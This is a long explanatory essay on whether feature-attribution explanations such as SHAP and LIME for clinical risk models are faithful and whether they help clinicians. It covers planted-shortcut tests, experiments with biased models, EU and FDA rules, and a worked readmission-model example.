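An explanation method would be easier to judge if we knew in advance what the model relied on. To arrange this, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original photographs could predict the new labels. They altered every photograph that had one of the new labels, for example by adding a watermark. A network that predicted the new labels with high accuracy had to be using the alteration.

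A correct saliency map would therefore place nearly all its attribution in the area where the alteration could appear, even in photographs without a watermark, since its absence is also informative. The researchers trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration, and 70% of the networks were more than 95% accurate. SHAP did best of the five methods they tested. When the alterations covered 40% of the image on average, SHAP placed 69% of its attribution there. A random map would have placed 40% there, so SHAP was only about halfway between a random map and a perfect one.

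SHAP was usually better at marking a watermark that was present than the place where one was missing, so a map that explains why a network found no disease may be misleading. SHAP also marked conspicuous watermarks more reliably than faint ones, although developers most need help with shortcuts they can't easily see.

Zhou and colleagues also followed the networks during training. As a network became more accurate, it had to rely more on the alteration, so its maps should have increasingly highlighted the alteration. SHAP's maps did so consistently for watermarks, but the trend was weak or noisy for most other combinations of method and alteration. Greater accuracy therefore did not reliably lead to better maps, even though the correct map had become simpler.

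Attention weights did worse in a similar test on beer reviews. The researchers labeled the reviews at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Because the labels were random, the model could reach its accuracy of more than 97% only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than they would have received if it had been spread evenly. The test used a small language model and doesn't directly show how attention behaves in the newer medical image models, but it is a reason to test their attention maps before relying on them.

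Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" with a planted answer before developers explain a real model. For the invented readmission model, developers could copy the patient records, assign readmission at random, and add a made-up ward code that matches the new outcomes. They would then train the model on these altered records and explain it with their usual software. If the model predicts well on altered records not used in training, nearly all the attribution should go to the ward code, whether the software computes conditional or interventional Shapley values. If a chart attributed much of the prediction to haemoglobin, that would suggest a fault in the software or its settings. The dry run tests only a simple case, because a real model combines many weak and related inputs.

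### Checking explanations of hospital risk models

Hospital records occasionally contain what looks like a correct answer to check an explanation against. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, studied models that predicted whether a patient on an Australian hospital ward would trigger an emergency alert within eight hours. The hospital's system recorded which measurement, such as blood pressure or oxygen saturation, triggered each alert. They calculated attributions with SHAP and with deep Taylor decomposition, a method that passes a neural network's output back through its layers and divides it among the inputs. For correctly predicted alerts, they checked whether the input with the largest attribution matched the recorded trigger.

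| Model and method | Top input matched the trigger | Top input was administrative, such as length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 48% | 37% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% | 13% |
| Neural network, deep Taylor decomposition | 73% | 2.7% |

When the researchers left out cases where the top input was administrative, the match rose to between 75% and 80% for all three models. XGBoost's low score therefore came mostly from the weight it gave to length of stay. That may be a correct description of the model, since a long stay can be a good indicator of general frailty. The trigger is what later happened to the patient, and a model may predict a fall in blood pressure from something else. The test shows how often a doctor could use the top input to guess what would go wrong, but it can't show whether SHAP described the model correctly.

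Brankovic and colleagues also compared the explanations with one another. The explanations had the same top input for 84% of patients in the alert data, but for only 55% in a separate model of children's readmission within 30 days. For readmission, they agreed on the top two inputs less than 1% of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from differences between the models, because the comparison included both XGBoost and neural networks.

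Recent work still finds large disagreements between explanation methods. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, and the highest rank correlation between any two was 0.11. This does not prove that any of them is faulty, because permutation importance measures how much accuracy falls when a feature's values are shuffled, while SHAP and LIME describe predictions. Shanklin and colleagues argue that evaluators must first work out what claim about the model an explanation amounts to, and then choose a test that fits the claim and the setting. For example, a doctor who wants to know why one patient's risk is high would learn little from a measure of the model's average accuracy.

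Disagreement between two runs of the same method is easier to interpret, because the model and the patient are the same in both runs and the difference must come from the explanation method. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review, warns that LIME can give materially different explanations for identical inputs because it samples the altered records at random. Developers can detect this by running LIME several times on the same record. If prior admissions rank first in one run and fifth in the next, they should use more samples or another method before showing anyone the explanation.

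## Testing how clinicians use explanations of wrong predictions

Developers who see an odd explanation chart can edit the input, retrain the model or run other checks to find the cause. A doctor who sees the same chart on a ward can do little more than accept or ignore the prediction. If explanations reliably helped clinicians notice wrong predictions, a hospital could use a fairly weak model with less risk. But they can also make a wrong prediction more convincing.

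### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

Researchers who test explanations on clinicians may measure how much the clinicians say they trust the model, how often they follow its advice, or how often they make correct decisions. An explanation can increase one of these without increasing the others.

Clinicians' stated trust in AI advice is a poor guide to whether they follow it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues showing that clinicians may report scepticism about AI advice but still rely on it. It also describes a 2024 chest X-ray experiment by Prinster and colleagues, in which doctors who saw explanations of the features in the individual image were more accurate and more receptive to the advice than doctors who saw explanations based on typical examples, though most were unaware of this influence.

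In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when a support tool suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to be more confident with the tool than without it, but their confidence did not follow the tool's accuracy.

Agreeing more often with a model's advice helps clinicians only when the advice is right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so it could not have detected over-reliance, where clinicians follow advice they should reject.

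Suppose doctors must decide whether to enrol patients in a discharge programme, and the readmission model's advice is either right or wrong. If the advice is right in a share *a* of cases, and doctors follow right advice at rate *R* and wrong advice at rate *W*, their share of correct decisions is

$$aR+(1-a)(1-W)$$

The table gives invented rates for two displays.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction plus chart |
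|---|---|---|
| Doctors follow right advice | 80% | 90% |
| Doctors follow wrong advice | 40% | 60% |
| Correct decisions if 80% of the advice is right | 76% | 80% |
| Correct decisions if 50% of the advice is right | 70% | 65% |

This chart makes all advice more persuasive. It helps on average if the model is right in more than two thirds of cases and does harm if it is right less often. Researchers who tested only the better model and reported only average accuracy would conclude that the chart works, even though it led doctors to follow wrong advice more often.

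Clinicians also follow wrong advice that comes without an explanation, so a useful explanation would have to reduce this kind of error. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

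### A deliberately biased model

The largest test with hospital clinicians is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant received nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

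Participants assessed two cases without a model and six with one. Three of the six had predictions from a standard model, and the other three had predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. A ninth case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see predictions alone and 226 to see predictions with image explanations.

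| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no model, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, participants who saw explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations may therefore have improved accuracy somewhat or reduced it slightly. Even a 7.2-point gain would not have offset the 11.3-point drop caused by the biased model.

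The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A developer could have used this to find the model's shortcut, but on average it did little to protect clinicians from being misled by the wrong predictions. Sarah Jabbour, the lead author, concluded that developers need better ways to tell clinicians why a model makes a decision.

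These were written cases, so participants could not examine a patient or order another test, either of which might have exposed some of the errors. But the result is strong evidence against relying on image explanations to make a poor model safe.

### Skin diagnosis by lay people and doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared several kinds of explanation and reported the results separately for right and wrong predictions. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each saw 12 images, and the model was right on ten of them.

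All participants saw the model's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images. The table shows how the model's help changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | Model right | Model wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
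| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that improved performance most when the model was right also hurt it most when the model was wrong. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding the written explanation raised performance by 4.8 points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a weaker model, the written explanation would do more harm than good when the model was right in fewer than about 58% of cases. That figure is rough because the differences between displays are uncertain and people might become more suspicious of a model that often makes mistakes.

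The language model was explaining a prediction made by a different model. When that model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, the explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Such a mismatch is a real sign of melanoma, but it was misleading here, and people without training had little chance of spotting the problem.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Without help, their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the model's errors.

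That conclusion is too strong, because accuracy of 11.5% can hardly fall. A physician who would have given one wrong diagnosis but copies a different one from the model has followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. To tell whether the physicians resisted the model's advice, we would need to know how often they adopted its wrong diagnosis.

Medical students were more likely than the physicians to diagnose correctly when the model was right but incorrectly when it was wrong, which suggests that experience offers some protection against the model's errors. But this pattern was 19 percentage points more common among physicians when they saw the prediction and written explanation before making their own diagnosis.

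In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article about the study, Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Their accuracy rose by about 26 points with the prediction alone and 18 with the written explanation, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Some recent results look more favourable. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. A control group worked without help. Three other groups each saw a different kind of output from the language model GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

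Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists recognising GPT-4's mistakes more often, but their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice give little support for this. Those figures are given as ranges because they vary with whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

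| Display | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists followed right diagnoses | Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw its reasoning as when they didn't. They followed its right diagnoses somewhat more often when they saw the reasoning, and GPT-4 also gave more right diagnoses when it produced the reasoning. The reasoning had no significant advantage in cases where all three displays were equally right or wrong, although those may be the cases where help matters least. The reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, so it may have had some benefit apart from GPT-4's accuracy.

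The list of five led radiologists to follow wrong advice far more often. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can seem complete, so doctors stop looking for other possibilities. Doctors normally work with such lists, so a familiar format isn't necessarily safe.

### Evidence that explanations help people reject bad advice

A few other studies suggest that explanations can help users when a model's prediction is wrong. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, users diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, then looked again with the model's help. When the model was wrong, their confidence fell by an average of 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without them. When it was right, their confidence rose more with explanations. Good explanations should have both effects, but the standard errors were large, and the result concerns users'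 confidence rather than the accuracy of their decisions.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, cites a study in which explanations improved clinicians' combined score for accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. That score could have risen just because clinicians accepted more right advice, as in the invented example above.

Other studies find that explanations have little effect. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

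Outside medicine, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from a model that combined photographs with technical specifications. Explanations made participants more likely to follow correct advice but no better at rejecting wrong advice. Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. These participants followed the model more often when the assessments agreed, although its advice was correct 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Showing a disagreement did not change their decisions.

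Showing doctors that several models agree could also make a shared mistake more persuasive. Mishra and colleagues cite one exception from earlier research, in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers specifically.

### Shapley charts and confidence

Most of these experiments used images or text, but the doctor with the readmission model sees a chart of attributions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of Shapley values with 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases such as loan applications, financial transactions and maternal health records. Everyone used the same display, and some reviews included no explanation.

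No version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy. Two versions correspond to the interventional and conditional values discussed earlier. The table gives odds ratios relative to no explanation, where 1 means no effect.

| Version | Odds of a correct decision | Odds of higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 |

Conditional values had almost no effect on accuracy but raised the odds of higher confidence by 58%. Their mathematical advantage for describing patients does not make them safer to show clinicians. The accuracy estimates are fairly imprecise, so the study can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm from either version.

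The model's own error had a much larger effect. The odds of a correct decision fell steeply as the error in the model's score increased, with an odds ratio of 0.19. Part of this drop probably occurred because some cases were hard for both the model and the analysts. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found that common technical measures, including a test of faithfulness, did not predict which explanations people would find clear or which would raise their confidence. A hospital therefore can't replace a test on clinicians with a better score on those measures.

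### What intensive care staff think of conflicting explanations

Clinicians may care more about the prediction than about the explanation. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care. They showed these clinicians two patients whom a model had correctly identified as likely to deteriorate, with explanations from two methods.

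For one patient, one method's main factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but the other method didn't list that vital sign at all. For the other patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The clinicians were not very concerned about these conflicts as long as the alerts were accurate. One nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because staff would still have to find out what was wrong. A doctor said that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion.

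This attitude makes sense for an alert meant mainly to send someone to the bedside, because the clinician can examine the patient and discover a false alarm fairly soon. A doctor who gets a wrong prediction of readmission cannot check it this way, since the outcome may be weeks away, so the doctor may depend more on the explanation.

The interviews provide evidence only about stated trust. Every prediction in the scenarios was correct, and the researchers did not measure whether the explanations changed decisions. Several participants found explanations most convincing when these matched their own thinking, so an explanation could make a wrong prediction more convincing to a clinician who has made the same mistake as the model.

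### How a hospital could test its own display

A hospital can run a test on past patients' records without affecting anyone's care. The test has to include predictions the hospital knows are wrong, and these are harder to identify for a risk model than for a diagnostic model. If the readmission model predicts a 38% risk and the patient does not return, the prediction may still have been right.

One solution is for developers to plant an error in a copy of the invented readmission model, such as making a ward code raise the predicted risk by 25 percentage points for no medical reason. They would then compute the charts from this copy, so that a correct explanation reveals the error. The hospital could also use real errors, such as predictions for dialysis patients if earlier tests had shown that the model seriously underestimates their risk.

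The hospital also needs a standard for the correct decision. Senior clinicians could read each full record without the model's output and decide whether the patient should enter the discharge programme. Cases on which they disagree are unsuitable. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* piloted its six simulated sepsis cases on other doctors in this way and found 93% agreement about which recommendations were safe.

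Clinicians would then decide from the record alone, see the model's output, and decide again. For each case, the software would randomly show either the prediction alone or the prediction with its chart. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording both decisions and counting changes from correct to incorrect as well as from incorrect to correct. The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

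| Outcome | Prediction alone | Prediction plus chart |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Right advice: share of incorrect first decisions that clinicians corrected | 50% | 60% |
| Wrong advice: share of correct first decisions that clinicians abandoned | 20% | 35% |

Here the chart makes clinicians more confident and more likely to follow the model, whether it is right or wrong. If 70% of first decisions are correct and half the predictions in the test are wrong, final accuracy is about 71% without the chart and 67% with it. If only 10% of predictions are wrong, as in normal use, final accuracy is about 82% without the chart and 84% with it. The hospital therefore has to adjust the test results for how often its model is wrong in practice, and should still report separately the harm to patients whose predictions were wrong.

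Asking clinicians for a first decision may itself make them more independent. Xu and colleagues recommend it for that reason, but Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped more when doctors saw them before forming their own ideas. If the hospital's software will show the risk as soon as a doctor opens the record, some clinicians in the test should also see it then. The hospital would compare these clinicians' final decisions, because they would have made no first decision from which to measure a change.

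Testing other displays can help explain the results. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* suggests testing a version that adds uncertainty information to the explanation. Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards that tell users what they can and cannot conclude from a chart. A hospital could also test these cards.

Showing clinicians sham charts would test whether they respond to what a chart contains or just to its presence. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used sham explanations made by shuffling the contributions among the inputs, and experts checked that none was medically plausible. The clinicians did not know that the explanations were faulty. If a hospital's clinicians follow the model as often with sham charts as with real ones, the real charts are not helping them judge the predictions.

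A convincing test needs many participants. Suppose clinicians follow 30% of wrong predictions without the chart and 40% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the hospital needs about 350 decisions on wrong predictions with the chart and 350 without it. If each clinician sees four wrong predictions each way, the test needs about 90 clinicians, and possibly more because decisions by the same person or about the same case tend to be similar. With 20 clinicians, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, so a hospital that finds no harm in such a small group should not conclude that the chart is safe.

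## Deciding whether to show explanations in patient care

After these tests, a hospital still has to decide whether clinicians should see the explanations. Researchers disagree about how much explanations matter in medicine, but their disagreement is mostly about models that predict well. Under all four main positions, an explanation can't justify treating patients with a model that predicts badly.

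### Four positions on performance and explanation

The philosopher Alex London (2019) argued that proven performance is what justifies using a model, as did Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021). Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls this view reliabilism and describes its rationale as a consistency argument: doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands if trials have shown that the drugs work, so they should hold models to the same standard.

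Grote replies that a model's test results don't carry over to new settings the way a drug's trial results do. A model may fail at another hospital because staff there label data differently, or because the patients or cameras are different. It may also have learned a shortcut, as the COVID-19 detectors had. These risks are a good reason to test a model again at each hospital that uses it, but a weaker reason to demand explanations. Grote concedes that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new patients.

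A reliabilist would say that a model that predicts poorly should not be used in patient care, with or without a chart explaining its predictions. But a low AUC would not rule out a model if a trial had shown that using it helped patients.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour but not make decisions about an individual patient. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), their reason is that clinicians often can't tell whether an explanation of a single prediction is sensible, so they rely on unwarranted intuition. On this view, developers may study the explanation charts of a model that predicts poorly, but clinicians should not see them.

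Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem mostly concerns images. When a heat map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. A glucose value in a patient's record has a clear meaning, so a clinician can consider whether the model's use of it makes sense. The clinician might also distrust a prediction after seeing that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless.

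But a doctor who understands an input may still misread its attribution. In an example by Günther and colleagues, age has an attribution of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and about zero for a 53-year-old. These attributions don't establish that the model would predict a higher risk if the first patient were older, though a doctor might conclude that. Günther and colleagues show a case in which the attributions for age rise with age while the prediction falls, because the attributions for other inputs change too.

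Clinicians could misread the readmission chart in a similar way. It attributes 12 points to prior admissions, but removing that information would lower the model's prediction by 14 points, from 38% to 24%. (All figures for this model are invented.) In the experiments with clinicians, attribution charts raised confidence without reliably improving decisions, which also supports Ghassemi and colleagues more than their critics.

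Cynthia Rudin defended a third position in 2019, that developers should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read directly. A short formula or point score needs no post hoc explanation, which may misdescribe the model. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke model that matched the most accurate machine learning methods and was as easy to read as a conventional clinical score.

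Grote distinguishes a strong version of this position, which requires simple models, from a moderate one, which combines neural networks with readable parts. An example of the moderate version is a network for mammograms that imitates how radiologists reason from earlier cases. Grote thinks the strong version may not be feasible in medicine and finds the moderate one more promising.

The usual objection to readable models is that they may be less accurate, but Cinà and colleagues argue that hospitals should weigh any loss case by case. More fundamentally, a readable model can still be wrong about patients. For example, a regression may show every reader the same misleading negative coefficient for one of two nearly identical blood tests. Readability doesn't improve a poor model, but it does make the model easier to reject, as it did when researchers noticed that a model treated asthma as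 protective.

Cinà and colleagues want explanation alongside clinical validation. Trials are slow and expensive, and their results can soon be out of date. Explanations could help developers discard implausible models before a trial and choose which variables to balance between its arms. Their preprint, *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022), stated that developers already discard "the vast majority of models" this way, but the published version says only that developers may do so.

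This argument's weakness is that it relies on plausibility. Developers who discard models with odd explanations will keep models whose shortcuts happen to look medically sensible. There is also little evidence that explanations protect patients once a model is in use. In the largest hospital experiment, clinicians did badly with a biased model whether or not they saw explanations. Cinà and colleagues accept that explanations are no substitute for rigorous evaluation. Explanations could therefore help repair a poor model but could not justify its use.

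The reliabilists are right that a hospital should decide whether to use a model based on its reliability. Explanations are useful for developing and auditing models, but showing an explanation chart at the bedside requires separate evidence that the chart improves decisions, because good predictions don't establish that.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for accuracy and explanation in high-risk systems. High-risk systems include many products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, and the sensitive uses listed in Annex III.

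*Article 15* of the amended text published by the European Commission requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life. The article sets no minimum figure and does not mention explanations.

*Article 13* requires the provider's instructions to state the system's accuracy and, where applicable, its ability to supply information that helps explain its output. When appropriate, the instructions must also give its performance for particular groups. A hospital should find both kinds of information in one document, but the article doesn't make either a condition of the other. It also doesn't require the provider to state how accurate the explanations are.

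Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output, detect unexpected performance, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice.

Patients may have a right to an explanation under *Article 86*. It applies when a hospital or other user bases a decision on an Annex III system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the patient considers harmful. The patient can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right does not depend on the system's accuracy, which is sensible because someone harmed by a bad prediction has especially good reason to ask.

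Article 86 doesn't specifically require attributions. Grote doubts that patients benefit from having to interpret charts and suggests that consent forms or clinicians give them more general information about how the model works.

Many clinical models fall outside this right. Annex III covers emergency triage and some decisions by public authorities about eligibility for healthcare, but not medical devices in general, so the right would not cover a readmission model regulated only as a medical device. Günther and colleagues point out that EU data protection law separately requires some explanation of solely automated decisions. That rule probably doesn't apply when a doctor considers a prediction and then decides independently.

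Most of these duties have not yet begun. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the new dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 13 to 15, for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 13 to 15, for Annex I products, including medical devices |
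| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other high-risk systems in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. The Commission can also limit requirements that duplicate protections in product law. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that medical devices will still be subject to both sets of rules.

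Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86, and the later amendment postponed other chapters of the Act but not the one containing that article. However, the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is uncertain how far a patient could rely on Article 86 before then.

### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, explanation can affect whether software counts as a medical device. Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets that exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January. The consultancy Innolitics provides a transcript, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

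To qualify, software must work with medical information but not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must also support a professional's judgement without replacing it, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

For this independent review, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the method, the data and the results of validation studies, so that clinicians can judge how well the software might perform for their patients. The output should also mention relevant unknowns, such as missing input values. The FDA links explanation to performance more closely than the EU does, because clinicians review validation results too. But it sets no minimum accuracy for this criterion and doesn't specifically ask for attributions.

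This arrangement can reduce outside checks on performance, because software that meets all the criteria is not a device and doesn't need the FDA's review as one. The exclusion relies on clinicians to recognise poor advice, and the experiments give little reason to expect that they will. The FDA does take automation bias into account, and it denies the exclusion to software for urgent decisions because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's advice.

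The FDA gives two examples close to the readmission model. It does not intend to enforce device requirements for certain software that predicts future cardiovascular events from information such as blood pressure and smoking, but it would regulate the same software if the predicted event were in the next 24 hours. A 30-day readmission model based on ordinary records looks more like the first example. But using an unexplained ward code as an input could be a problem, because the FDA expects accepted sources to support an input's relevance to patient care.

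An AI system that reads chest X-rays and software that makes recommendations directly to patients both remain devices, however good their explanations are. According to the FDA's page on the decision support guidance, the agency's existing digital health policies continue to apply to such devices. The guidance does not set out the requirements for them, so it does not make their explanations conditional on a level of performance.

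### Three decisions about the readmission model

The law therefore leaves the hospital to decide whether its model predicts well enough to justify showing its explanations. The readmission model had a Brier score of 0.158, where lower is better. Predicting a 20% risk for every patient scored 0.160, logistic regression 0.156 and the strongest rival 0.151. If the model's predictions typically differ from the rival's by 8 percentage points, a test on 2,000 patients would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.004 to 0.010 for the difference in their scores. The rival's advantage would then be unlikely to be due to chance.

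The best estimate of the model's excess error is at least 0.007, so its predictions typically differ from the true risk by at least √0.007, or about 8.4 percentage points. That is a large error when the average risk is 20%.

| Use | Does the model pass? | What the hospital may show |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Yes, if the explanation software passes its own checks | All the charts, to developers |
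| Publishing risk factors | No, because a rival predicts much better | Results from the rival, after further checks |
| Display at the bedside | No, because the predictions are too poor | Neither this model's risk nor its chart |

For debugging, developers should first confirm that the software detects a planted ward code. They can then explain why the model and its rival disagree by subtracting one model's attributions from the other's. The differences show how much each input contributes to the gap between the two predictions, provided that the models have the same average prediction and the software fills in missing inputs the same way for both.

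Suppose the model predicts 35% for a patient and the rival model predicts 23%. If the ward code adds 9 percentage points in the model and none in the rival, it accounts for 9 of the 12 points of disagreement. The rival could be wrong, so developers should compare both models' predictions with the outcomes of all patients with that code.

The hospital should not publish this model's charts as evidence about risk factors. The rival model is a better candidate, but it must still pass the checks for shortcuts and agree with other good models. Even with an excess error of only 0.001, its conditional attributions would guarantee the order of two inputs only if their average attribution sizes differed by more than about 4.5 points. The hospital should therefore report groups of inputs with ranges instead of a precise ranking.

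Before deciding whether to show a model's explanations, a hospital has to decide whether to show its predictions. It has no reason to show a black-box model's predictions when a simple regression predicts better. If the hospital cannot replace a vendor's model, it can switch the display off.

Rudin's argument would favour the regression over the rival, but here the regression is substantially less accurate. Its excess error is at least 0.005, so its predictions are typically at least 7 percentage points from the true risk. A regression with interactions chosen by clinicians might close some of the gap. Otherwise, the hospital should use the rival, provided it is well calibrated and useful at the discharge programme's risk threshold.

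The hospital then needs to decide separately whether to show the rival's chart. If clinicians respond to it as they did in the invented test of the hospital's display, the chart improves average accuracy only when fewer than about 22% of predictions are wrong. A hospital whose error rate is near that limit should show the risk without the chart. Even if the rate is well below the limit, the hospital should consider whether the chart's harm to patients with wrong predictions outweighs its average benefit.

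After withdrawing the old model, the hospital should keep a copy of it, the patient inputs it used and the software settings, because a patient may still ask why the software flagged them last year.

### Wording for charts and explanation cards

Labels such as "risk factors" can turn a description of a model into a claim about patients. The wording below avoids this.

| Misleading wording | More accurate wording |
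|---|---|
| Low haemoglobin caused this patient's high risk | The model relied on low haemoglobin in this prediction |
| Treating low haemoglobin would lower the risk by 6 points | This chart does not show the effect of treatment |
| The main risk factors for readmission | The inputs this model relied on most at this hospital |
| Prior admissions: +12 points | Prior admissions account for 12 points of the difference from the model's average prediction |

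The phrase "the model relied on" suits interventional Shapley values better than conditional ones, which can be nonzero for an input the model does not use. If the chart shows conditional values, the hospital could say that an input "carried information about the model's prediction".

An explanation card can include such qualifications. The SHAP card that Günther and colleagues propose also plots the attributions of the 50 most similar patients, so a doctor can see whether an attribution is typical. It then varies one input for each of these patients and shows the range of changes in the prediction. If the range is too wide, a doctor cannot tell from the chart how the prediction would respond to a change in that input.

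Their card describes how the model behaves, so a hospital should add information about how well it predicts. A short version for the rival model might read as follows (the figures are invented):

> **This patient's predicted risk of readmission within 30 days is 35%.** Of 400 earlier patients with predictions between 30% and 40%, 34% were readmitted. The model's average prediction is 20%. Prior admissions account for 9 percentage points of the difference, blood tests for 3 and all other inputs for 3. Among the 50 most similar patients, the contribution of prior admissions ranged from 6 to 11 points. The chart describes the model and does not show what caused the risk or what treatment would change it. Haemoglobin was missing today, so the software used last week's value. We have not tested the model adequately in patients on dialysis. We last checked its performance in November 2026.

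The range of 6 to 11 points describes variation among similar patients, not a margin of error for the true attribution. Günther and colleagues suggest that the cards could help providers meet Article 13 and help hospitals prepare explanations under Article 86. They have not yet tested the cards on users, so a hospital should check that clinicians read and understand the qualifications.

### When to withdraw the display

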